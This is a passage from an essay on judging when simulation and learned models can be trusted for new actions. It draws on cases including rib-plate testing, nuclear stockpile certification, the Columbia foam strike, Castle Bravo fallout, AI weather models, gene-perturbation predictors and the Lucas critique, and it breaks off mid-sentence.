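Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied V&V 40 to a titanium plate that surgeons fix to a broken rib. Manufacturers test such plates by bending them between four rollers, and Park and Lee simulated this test for two purposes. In the first, the simulation would be the only evidence that a longer plate with more screw holes is as strong as the existing one. In the second, it would supplement physical tests of plates curved to fit the chest. In both cases a broken plate could mean another operation, so the two uses differed only in the model's influence on the decision. Park and Lee allowed the simulation an error of 5% when it was the only evidence and 10% when it supplemented physical tests.

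Researchers bent five real plates with eight holes each, but one slipped, leaving four results. The simulated plate was 2.2% too stiff, and the force needed to bend it permanently was 2.6% too high. At a displacement of 10 millimetres, the force was 4.8% too low. The errors on all five measures were within 5%, but two were larger than the estimated uncertainty could explain.

But this was partly calibration, because Park and Lee had set the friction between the plate and the rollers by trying six values and comparing the results with the same experiment. Only two of the six, 0.1 and 0.15, kept every measure within 5%. If they had taken a value of 0.2 from a handbook, the model would have failed.

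The curved plates were a better test, because Park and Lee kept the settings from the flat plate and bent ten new specimens. The errors rose to as much as 7%, which was acceptable for supplementary evidence but would have been too high if the model were the only evidence.

The model predicted that lengthening the plate by two or four holes would change the results by less than 0.2%, but nobody bent a longer plate to check. The prediction is probably right, because the rollers always bend the same short stretch of plate and the extra length lies outside them. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about how a longer plate would hold up on a patient's chest. Park and Lee conclude that someone would have to test the longer plates before relying on the simulation alone.

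They also set low targets for the number of specimens and test conditions because few were available. This reverses the standard's logic, in which the risk determines how much evidence is enough. An overseer given a table of targets that a model has met should ask whether people set those targets before or after they knew what evidence they had.

### The nuclear stockpile

The US nuclear weapons programme has probably made the largest shift from physical tests to models. The country carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, the last on 23 September 1992. Since then, three national laboratories have had to judge whether ageing weapons are still safe and reliable without exploding any. In 2001 they began developing a common method, the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2006 that the agency in charge had endorsed QMU as its principal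 method.

A 2005 report by Eardley and colleagues for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, describes QMU in terms of performance "gates", conditions that a system must meet to work. For each gate, the margin M is the distance between the expected value and the limit, and U is the uncertainty about that distance. A higher ratio M/U means more confidence that the system will meet the condition.

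The method works for any engineered system, including a water main. If engineers expect a peak of 11.5 bar in a pipe rated at 16, the margin is 4.5 bar. If they could be wrong by 1.5 bar in total, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3. Suppose they learn that rust may have taken 5 bar off the pipe's strength. Neither the pipe nor the plan has changed, but the uncertainty is now larger than the margin, so the ratio falls below 1 and the pipe may burst. The engineers can raise the ratio by lowering the flow, which increases the margin, or by testing the iron, which reduces the uncertainty.

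The weak part of the ratio is the uncertainty, U, because it includes only the errors that somebody has thought of. If the margin, M, is well studied but U is a guess, the ratio can look much more precise than it is. The National Research Council reviewed QMU at the request of Congress and stressed that it does not replace the existing ways of assessing weapons. The reviewers considered it a sound and valuable framework, according to the National Academies, but a senior manager at Sandia, one of the laboratories, told them that quantifying uncertainty was so far a goal and not a reality.

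People can compare simulations of old warhead designs with records of past explosions. A new design has no such records, so records from older weapons help only to the extent that the new design resembles them. In 2007 JASON reviewed a plan to certify a replacement warhead without an explosive test. It concluded that certification was not yet assured and asked for more experiments and analysis of how the warhead might fail.

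According to the National Academies, the laboratories' directors must write to the Secretary of Energy every year with their assessment of the stockpile and their opinion on whether explosive testing needs to resume. TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright confirmed at a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the laboratories had certified the weapons again. Another official put the number of non-explosive tests at more than a thousand a year. In October 2025, President Trump had ordered nuclear testing to resume, without specifying whether he meant explosions. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that a State Department official has justified the preparations by pointing to suspected Chinese tests, an argument that does not depend on the simulations having failed.

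This history shows that a government can base very serious decisions on models for 34 years, but it is weaker evidence that the models are right. Each annual certification is a judgment that the weapons would work, and nobody has exploded one in that time to check. The conditions were also unusually good, and a water company assessing a new chemical would have none of the same advantages. The weapons laboratories have data from a thousand past explosions, test parts constantly, and employ experts whose main job is to assess designs they already know.

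### Video models as judges of robots

Physicists can read the equations in a weapons simulator, but a learned world model usually has no such equations, so people have to test it almost entirely by comparing its predictions with reality. The FDA's guidance leaves out models based purely on machine learning.

Google DeepMind has made one of the more thorough comparisons. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a video model can be used to evaluate the policies that control a two-armed robot. The researchers further trained Veo 2, which generates videos from text, on recordings of robots. From the first images from the robot's four cameras and the movements the policy has chosen, the model generates video of what would follow. The policy reacts to the generated images as if they were real. A person then watches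 the eight-second video and marks the task as a success or a failure.

The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tabletop tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They ran each of 80 combinations of scene and instruction both in the simulator and on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

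To measure the ranking, the team used a score called mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σ (largest real gap between policy i and any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it).

The sum covers all n policies, and a perfect ranking scores 0. If the simulator's only mistake is to reverse the order of two policies with real success rates of 70% and 72%, the score stays close to 0. Reversing two policies with real success rates of 30% and 90% raises the score much more.

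The more interesting tests used scenes unlike the training data. The team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to pick up, then built the same scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower its success rate the most, followed by the cloth, and that the toys would lower it the least. The MMRV was 0.06, so at least one pair was in the wrong order, but the mistake was small. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. If that comes from only four points, one for each kind of change, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

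A good ranking is enough when an overseer has to choose between two valve sequences. It doesn't answer the question of whether the chance of a burst is below 1 in 10,000. A simulator with a steady bias can still help if people run some trials both ways and use the difference as a correction:

corrected rate = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials.

If a robot succeeds in 60% of 10,000 simulated runs, and its success rate in 80 real trials is 12 percentage points higher than in matching simulations, the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 72%. This correction hardly helps with rare harms. If none of the 80 real trials causes an injury, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the injury rate. A million more simulated runs can lower that bound only if we already trust the simulator to predict injuries.

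Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to search for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The real robot did the same when the team set up the scenes with props. A model can be much less accurate for this use, because people can check each alarm and a false one only wastes some time. But the published results are examples, with no count of false alarms or missed dangers.

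The generated videos also have obvious faults. In one, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another. Contact with small objects is generally hard to simulate. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Xiaoma Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can hide physical errors, and that a simulator's value as a judge depends on how independent it is of the system it judges. In the DeepMind study, both the policies and the video model learned from recordings of similar robot tasks, so they may share some blind spots.

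Choromanski and colleagues note that physics simulators have been substantially predictive for autonomous driving, while the same approach is still young for robots that handle objects. But predicting how traffic will develop isn't enough to establish that a car is safe. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a model may learn from observation that collisions are more common in poor visibility without learning how reducing visibility would change the car's safety. Zou adds that engineers validate a car under particular assumptions about weather and sensors, so a person or a system has to detect when those assumptions no longer hold on the road.

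### Truth and adequacy

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made the best-known argument against using the language of validation at all in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, because such a proof requires a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where people know everything that matters. A river or an aquifer is an open system. Geologists measure the rock at a few boreholes, guess what lies between them, and add assumptions about rainfall and flow.

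If the model's prediction fails, the fault may lie in the model or in any of these assumptions. If it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled, as they did with the wave speed and the flow meter, or a quite different model might have fitted just as well. So it is a logical fallacy to conclude from a correct prediction that the model is true. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that repeated matches can confirm a model, but only partially. They objected to the word "validated" because it suggests that a model is true, and they thought models were most useful for questioning existing ideas and exploring what might happen.

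The argument is correct, and it applies to the pressure model as much as to any model of a river. But unaided judgment also relies on unproven beliefs, so the argument isn't a reason to go back to it.

In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should instead ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. That depends on how well the model matches what it represents, and also on who will use it, how and in what circumstances. A model that falsely treats the main as one uniform pipe may be adequate for deciding whether the pressure will stay below 16 bar, but useless for finding the joint that will leak first. A far more accurate model that takes three days to run would be inadequate for a crew who need an answer by 2 a.m.

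The FDA's last assessment fits this view, since it covers whether the evidence supports using the model for its stated role. But a claim that a model is adequate is also a claim about the world and needs its own evidence. A good match with past data is strong evidence only if an inadequate model would be unlikely to produce it, and with enough tuning, even an inadequate model can be expected to match. For a novel action, someone has to forecast how wrong the model will be in conditions where nobody has checked it. This is often easier than forecasting the outcome itself, because a rough estimate of the error is enough when the margin is wide.

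An error of 1 bar doesn't matter for a pipe with 4.5 bar to spare, but if the fish model predicts that 0.8% of the trout will die and the limit is 1%, a true figure a third higher would exceed the limit. The company can sometimes solve this without a better model by halving the dose, if that still treats the water, so that the same error no longer matters.

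## New actions outside a model's tested range

Halving the dose keeps the water company close to conditions it has already measured. Other steps in the plan may call for an action nobody has tried. How far the engineers should trust a model's prediction then depends mostly on what makes the action new.

### Larger doses, new combinations and missing mechanisms

An action can fall outside the tested range in three ways:

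- **A larger dose of a known mechanism.** The company has stopped water moving at 0.3 metres per second, and the plan calls for stopping it at 0.5.
- **Known mechanisms in a new combination.** The company has records of valve closures and of pump failures, but never of both in the same minute.
- **A mechanism the model lacks.** The new chemical kills the insects that the fish eat, and the river model contains no insects.

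Equations often work well for actions larger than those tested. In the surge formula, for example, the surge is proportional to the change in flow speed, which follows from conservation of mass and momentum. Those laws hold at both 0.3 and 0.5 metres per second, so tests at the lower speed are good evidence about the higher one, as long as nothing else changes.

A model that has only learned patterns from records has no such support. As an extreme case, suppose a program answers every query by looking up the most similar closure on record. With a wave speed of 1,300 metres per second, stopping water at 0.3 metres per second causes a surge of 3.9 bar. The program would also predict 3.9 bar for the new closure at 0.5 metres per second, while the formula gives 6.5. Neural networks are more sophisticated, but they have a related problem, because many different curves fit the records equally well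 up to 0.3, and the records can't be used to tell which is right at 0.5.

For a new combination of actions, a model needs to include the mechanism behind each action and how the mechanisms affect each other. Adding a pump's 5 bar to the surge from a valve, as in the earlier example, is reasonable because pressure waves in a pipe roughly add up. Adding the separate effects of two treatment chemicals could be badly wrong, because they may be harmless on their own but react with each other.

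If a model lacks the relevant mechanism, its prediction usually looks no different from a good one. The error bars don't show the omission, because the program computes them from the uncertainties that somebody entered. A river model without insects could predict a fish mortality of 0.2%, plus or minus 0.1%, however many insects a chemical kills.

The same action can be new in more than one way. A larger dose can set off a mechanism that was absent at smaller doses, and this could happen in the company's own main.

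### A pocket of vapour in the main

The proof about the valve gave a peak pressure of 11.5 bar, assuming that the main stays full of water. That assumption fails in the proof's own worst case. The surge of 6.5 bar travels along the pipe to the reservoir, reflects, and returns to the valve as a drop of about the same size below the static pressure. The static pressure is 5 bar above atmospheric, so a drop of 6.5 bar would leave −1.5 bar. But even cold water boils at about −1 bar, so a pocket of vapour opens next to the valve. When the water rushes back, the pocket collapses and the water slams into the closed valve.

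*Large water-hammer pressure for column separation in pipelines* examines this sequence in a simple system of a reservoir, a pipe and a valve. The pocket's collapse sends out a second pressure wave. Where this wave overlaps with the original one, they produce a short pulse that can exceed the pressure given by the surge formula. Bergant, Simpson and Tijsseling (2006), in *Water hammer with column separation*, list closed ends, high points and changes of slope as places where such pockets can form. Another review with the same main title dates the discovery of column separation to the late 19th century and the recognition of its danger to the 1930s. For decades, then, an engineer could have applied the surge formula correctly and seen little reason to worry about a higher peak.

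No pocket forms at the valve if the pressure drop stays below 6 bar. At a wave speed of 1,300 metres per second, that means a flow of about 0.46 metres per second or less. At the top of a hill, where the static pressure might be only 2 bar, the limit is about 0.23 metres per second. The surge formula's result rises smoothly past both limits. It gives 6.0 bar for 0.46 metres per second and 6.1 bar for 0.47, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the pipe behaves differently at the higher speed.

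In this case, a more detailed simulator that tracks pressure over time but doesn't include vapour would show a sign of the problem, because it would output −1.5 bar, which is lower than a perfect vacuum. An overseer can easily have software flag impossible outputs like this. The engineers can then lower the flow, close the valve more slowly, or switch to a simulator that includes vapour pockets, as commercial packages have done since the late 20th century. But many models that leave out a mechanism still produce possible outputs, such as a river model that omits insects but predicts a possible number of fish.

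### The foam that hit Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers had tried to work out the damage with an equation called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it as

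p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6)),

where p is how deep the debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, V is its speed at right angles to the surface, V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had derived the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and later adapted it to tiles. The 0.0195 comes from experiments, so Crater is partly a curve drawn through test results. This gives it less support outside the tests than the surge formula has.

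Crater's users normally applied it to small pieces of ice. The foam compared with its limits as follows:

| Quantity | Tested or approved range | Foam that hit Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |

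How novel an action looks can depend on which quantity people compare. Of the equation's four inputs, shown in the first four rows, three were within their limits and the fourth was too large by a factor of three. By volume, however, the foam was 400 times larger than anything in the tests.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this for two reasons. Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles, and it left out a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Leaving out that layer did make the prediction too pessimistic. But the test results were weak evidence, because they all came from small projectiles and nobody knew whether Crater would still overestimate the damage at 400 times the volume. By contrast, engineers who assume that a pipe wall is thinner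 than it really is have a physical reason to expect their calculations to err on the safe side.

The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Other available programs could handle larger debris, but Boeing and NASA hadn't approved them, because checking them against test results would take time.

The fatal damage was probably to the hard panels on the wing's leading edge, not to the tiles. For these panels, the engineers used a similar equation that others had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario they considered, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They reasoned that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further. In July 2003, investigators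 fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a panel at 777 feet per second. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that it punched a hole about 16 inches across, which surprised the people running the test.

Both equations gave alarming answers, and people found reasons to dismiss them. In each case the overseers had to judge how the equation's errors would change outside its tested range, which they couldn't work out from the equation itself. Photographs of the wing in orbit might have helped. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, asked for them and warned that without them the analyses might give answers "ranging from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". NASA managers had an image request to the military cancelled within 90 minutes.

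### Castle Bravo

Popular histories present the Castle Bravo nuclear test as a classic case of a missing mechanism. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll. It produced 15 megatons, roughly twice what the designers had calculated. (The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* puts the expected yield at 6 megatons.) According to the usual account, the designers had overlooked a reaction in which fast neutrons split lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, and produce tritium, a fusion fuel.

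Bates and Chadwick (2024) call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that physicists knew little about the reaction before the test. A Los Alamos paper published on the day of the explosion gave an estimate of how readily one part of the reaction occurs, and by July a new estimate for the whole reaction was more than six times higher. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern programs, it found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own programs. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers had wrong figures for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

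This correction is probably right, since two laboratories with separate programs agree. Outsiders can't check it in detail because, as *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) explains, the full calculations are in a journal that requires a security clearance. The correction is also a warning that people may blame a bad prediction on a plausible missing mechanism, add it to the model, and leave the actual fault in place.

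The yield was also less surprising than the popular account suggests. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013) reports that the designers had given an upper limit about two weeks before the test, and that they thought 15 megatons was possible though unlikely. Their best estimate was badly wrong, but their range included the actual yield. The task force used the upper limit, rather than the most probable yield, when deciding how to protect people.

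The forecast of radioactive fallout is a better example of a mechanism that people left out. The forecasters thought that debris carried into the stratosphere would stay there long enough to become harmless. This seemed to fit the Ivy Mike test of 1952, after which researchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. The forecasters therefore modelled the source of the fallout as a cylinder 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. They weren't certain about this, so they added three margins of safety:

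- They counted 12 hours of fallout, although past experience suggested 6.
- They included particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of 100, which doubled the danger area.
- They widened the area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

Even with these margins, the forecast showed the inhabited islands as safe. But the explosion lifted large coral particles into a cloud about 100 miles wide, and they fell back within hours. Potentially lethal fallout began reaching the uninhabited northern part of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within 5 hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

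All three margins adjusted quantities already in the model, such as particle size, and none allowed for dangerous amounts of debris falling from a much wider cloud. The forecast would still have been wrong with a more accurate estimate of the yield. A later test in the same series yielded 7 megatons, and its cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that Bravo would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even at its design yield.

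Simple extrapolation did no better. Months before the test, scientists had scaled up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada. After the test, researchers scaled it to 15,000 kilotons by the cube root of the yield, which multiplies distances by about 24. Even with the actual yield, the resulting pattern missed the inhabited atolls. The scaled pattern was based on a cloud over dry desert, but the test's cloud formed over a coral reef and rose into the stratosphere.

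### Weather models and storms they haven't seen

In cases like Columbia and Bravo, people learn after the harm is done that an action was outside the model's range. With learned models, researchers can create the same situation safely by leaving something out of the training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could forecast cyclones stronger than any it was trained on. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a weather forecasting model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data. For another, they removed all cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-point scale. They then tested the versions on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Both were about equally good at forecasting global weather, but the version trained without strong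 cyclones couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the category 5 ones accurately. An overseer who looked only at average accuracy wouldn't have noticed any difference between the versions.

In further versions of the network, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions retained some skill at forecasting category 5 cyclones in that basin. This is a real success, because the network applied what it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere to a basin where it had been trained on none.

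*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), a later study by the same group, found a similar pattern in a real event. A storm in April 2024 brought Dubai about twice as much rain as any storm in the training data for that region. GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, still forecast it eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model's training on similar storms in other parts of the world, and found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai.

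Physical equations seem to retain an advantage when the data contain nothing comparable. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models tended to underestimate record heat and wind, and that their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The program that looks up the most similar valve closure would fail in roughly the same way.

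Models can also do poorly on rare events that break no records. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) evaluated the AI model Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

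Newer models are better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two versions built for operational use improved on a leading physics-based system, by a larger relative margin near cyclones than globally. This is a reason not to treat the failures of older models as permanent. But the study didn't remove strong cyclones from the training data, so it doesn't answer Sun and colleagues' question about storms stronger than any in the training data.

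These results suggest that the water company should treat a new place differently from a new extreme. A model trained on hundreds of towns might predict how a main in another town will respond to an ordinary closure, even if that town has never had one. The company should be much warier of using the model for a surge larger than any recorded in those towns.

### Pairs of genes

Biologists have run a similar test for new combinations. They change the activity of one or two genes in a cell and measure how all the other genes respond. There are too many pairs to try them all, so a model that could predict the effects of untried pairs would be useful. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) and two other deep learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

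In one of their tests, the data covered 100 genes that biologists had activated singly and 124 pairs that they had activated together. The models received the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other pairs. The main rival was a baseline that just adds up the effects of the two genes:

predicted change from A and B together = change from A + change from B.

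None of the seven models outperformed the simple baselines, which by design ignore any interaction between the genes. The results therefore provide no evidence that these more complicated models can predict interactions, which are the main reason to worry about a new combination.

*Systema* found that an even simpler method performed comparably to established models across ten datasets when tested on genes not perturbed in the training data. For every gene, this method predicts the average response to all the perturbations in the training data. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a stimulus. However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites recent comparisons in which foundation models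 do better on other measures, and recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use.

An overseer can use this method whatever the outcome in biology. Before trusting a complex model's prediction about a valve closure during a pump failure, the engineers can check whether its past predictions were more accurate than simply adding the pressure changes each event causes alone. If they weren't, the model's prediction that the combination is safe adds very little evidence.

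### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make accurate predictions without having learned the mechanism behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Kepler described the shapes of the orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. Kepler's description is enough to predict where a planet will be next year, but Newton's law also covers cases nobody has observed, such as how the orbits would change if a star suddenly lost half its mass.

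Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated orbits. They then gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the forces on the planets, to see how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly. This one failed to do so, although it predicted the orbits very accurately. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens (units of training data) and a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model.

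In the same test on the board game Othello, networks tended instead to treat different positions as alike if the same moves were legal next. A network trained on valve logs could make a similar mistake, treating two states of the main as alike because operators usually do the same thing in both, even though the pressures differ.

The failure isn't inevitable, because *From Kepler to Newton* traces it partly to design choices. When the researchers restricted the network to a planet's most recent positions, it could no longer make predictions by fitting a curve to the whole orbit, and representations of gravitational force emerged. But the researchers already knew that recent positions and speeds are enough to determine an orbit. Nobody yet knows which restriction would make a network learn how an unfamiliar chemical harms fish.

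Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that did better on their test performed better when retrained for new tasks that rely on the same mechanism. The test therefore gives an overseer some evidence about performance outside the training data. But people can use it only if they already have a candidate for the true mechanism to compare the network with.

Such comparisons require shared test environments, which have been lacking for learned world models. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) gives the example of two research projects that used supposedly the same environment, called Two-Room, but whose code for it differed by 81 deletions, 86 additions and 18 updates. The paper introduces a platform that provides common versions, and *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes how researchers can vary the appearance, geometry and physics of its environments separately. Researchers should then be able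 to tell whether a model fails because an object has a new colour or a new weight. In the water main example, a model that fails when someone repaints the valve needs more varied pictures, whereas one that fails when the valve becomes heavier may have learned the wrong physics.

### Measuring the distance from the data

Overseers can't run a controlled experiment for every leaf, so they need cheaper ways to notice that an action is new. The simplest is to measure how far it lies from past cases. Checking each variable against its range is a start, but it misses unusual combinations. Suppose people use more water on hot days, so that the flow and the temperature have a correlation of 0.9. For two correlated quantities, statisticians often use the Mahalanobis distance D, where

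D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

Here x and y are the number of standard deviations that each quantity lies from its average, and r is the correlation. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the flow is 1.5 above and the temperature 1.5 below, D is about 6.7, although each value is normal by itself. This could happen when firefighters draw water on a freezing night. A planner that searches millions of options may find such combinations much more often than the company's operators did.

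This method can only use recorded variables. It also treats every large distance as suspicious, even if the variable has no effect on the outcome, and small distances as safe. A small increase in speed, from 0.45 to 0.5 metres per second, is enough to open a vapour pocket. The relevant change is in the mechanism, and the data may provide no way to measure it.

### Comparing several models

Another method is to run several models on the same question and treat differences between their predictions as a warning. This works because models that fit the same records can still diverge where there are no records. The differences can also show which measurements would help to decide between the models. After Bravo, three groups reconstructed the fallout. One attributed about 90% of it to the wide head of the mushroom cloud, while another attributed 80% to the narrow stem. All three reconstructions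 fitted the island readings reasonably well but differed over large areas of open sea where nobody had measured Bravo's fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet compare them with ocean samples taken after a similar test in May 1954, and the samples clearly count against the reconstruction based on the stem.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence. Before the Bravo test, the official forecast and the fallout pattern scaled up from Nevada both put the inhabited atolls outside the danger zone. Ten networks trained on the same data without strong cyclones would probably all predict that the next storm will be weak. Five simulators based on the surge formula will all give 11.5 bar for the water main. A simulator that includes vapour pockets would give a different figure, so the company gains more from a model built on different assumptions than from another of the same kind.

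### Asking what differs between two settings

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out conditions, known as transportability conditions, under which people can use the result of an action in one setting to infer its result in another. The first step is to state which parts of the causal model differ between the settings and which stay the same.

In the earlier table of valve closures, quick closures caused leaks 2% of the time at low pressure and 20% at high pressure, or 11% overall if both kinds of day are equally common. Suppose a neighbouring town has high pressure on nine days out of ten. If P\* stands for probabilities in that town and z for the pressure, then

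P\*(leak | do(quick)) = Σ P(leak | do(quick), z) × P\*(z) = 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%.

The company can calculate the leak rate for the other town without closing a valve there, because it only needs to know how often the pressure there is high. But the calculation is right only if a quick closure at a given pressure is equally likely to cause a leak in both towns. It fails if the neighbouring town has older pipes, and the company can't detect this from the mathematics unless someone includes pipe age among the things that might differ. The calculation also gives no leak rate for a pressure the company has never recorded. With letters to residents, earlier results may not hold even in the same town, because people can change how they respond.

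This method usefully replaces a vague question, "is this situation similar enough?", with a list of specific claims that people can investigate. An engineer can look up the age of the pipes in an afternoon, for example. But writing the right list requires knowing what makes pipes leak, and perhaps nobody knows enough about a river with a new chemical in it to write such a list.

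## Actions whose effects depend on how people respond

An iron pipe responds to a pressure surge in the same way whether or not the water company has announced it. Residents who receive a notice to boil their water may remember earlier notices, ask a neighbour, or decide that the company is just being careful. The effect of the notice depends on what they believe, which can change from one notice to the next.

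Rundblad, Knapton and Hunter (2014), in *The Causes and Circumstances of Drinking Water Incidents Impact Consumer Behaviour*, compared two British incidents about a year and 68 miles apart. In Northamptonshire in 2008, a rabbit got into a treatment works, and the water company told 258,000 people to boil their water. In Gloucestershire in 2007, floods shut down a treatment works. When the supply returned, the company first told people not to drink the water, and a week later told them to boil it. Among people who answered the surveys, 95.0% avoided drinking unboiled tap water in Northamptonshire, but only 70.7% in Gloucestershire. The shares who also avoided using it to prepare food and brush their teeth were lower, at 64.6% and 51.7%. Fewer than one household in five replied, so the true rates could be quite different.

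The same team's earlier survey of the flood incident, *Communication, perception and behaviour during a natural disaster*, found that the share of people drinking unboiled tap water rose from 9.4% to 29.3% when the notice changed from "Do Not Drink" to "Boil Water". Perhaps people took the milder wording to mean the danger had passed.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why records of past behaviour can be a poor guide to a new policy. The argument, now known as the Lucas critique, goes roughly like this:

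1. Forecasters fit a model to past data. It predicts the economy's next state from its present state, the government's actions and some fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that people spend.
2. Those numbers summarise decisions that people made.
3. People made these decisions partly on the basis of what they expected the government to do.
4. If the government adopts a new rule and people learn of it, they expect different things and decide differently, so the numbers change.
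5. A simulation that changes the policy but keeps the old numbers therefore describes people who haven't noticed the change.

In an invented example, the water company's supply is contaminated 12 times over ten years. Under its old rule, the company waits for strong evidence before sending a notice. It sends 10 notices, 8 of them justified, and misses the other 4 contaminations. Each household boils its water if the expected harm from drinking it outweighs the nuisance of boiling. Suppose drinking contaminated water does £10 of harm on average, and the nuisance is equivalent to between £0 and £10 of harm, spread evenly across households. When 80% of notices are justified, ignoring one does £8 of harm on average, so the 80% of households that put the nuisance below £8 boil their water.

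The company is now considering a cautious new rule. Under this rule, it would send 60 notices and catch all 12 contaminations. Only 20% of the notices would be justified, so ignoring one would cost £2 on average.

| | Old rule | New rule, predicted from old records | New rule, once households adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices in ten years | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of notices that are justified | 80% | 20% | 20% |
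| Households that boil after a notice | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Contaminations during which an average household drinks unboiled water | 5.6 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

Going by the old records, the new rule would cut exposure by more than half, but the rule actually increases exposure by about 70%. The records were accurate, and the 80% figure could have predicted the response to every notice for ten years. This is why Lucas argued that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare policies.

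Causal models don't automatically avoid this problem. The "do" calculation changes only the equation for the company's own choice, but here the households' equation changes too. A randomised trial under the old rule wouldn't help either, because it would measure the 80% very precisely without providing any information about the 20%.

The error can also go the other way. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits as if firms expected every tax change to last for ever. But firms have an extra reason to buy during a temporary credit, because the equipment will be worth more once new buyers have to pay full price again. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15%, a credit that comes and goes frequently has about

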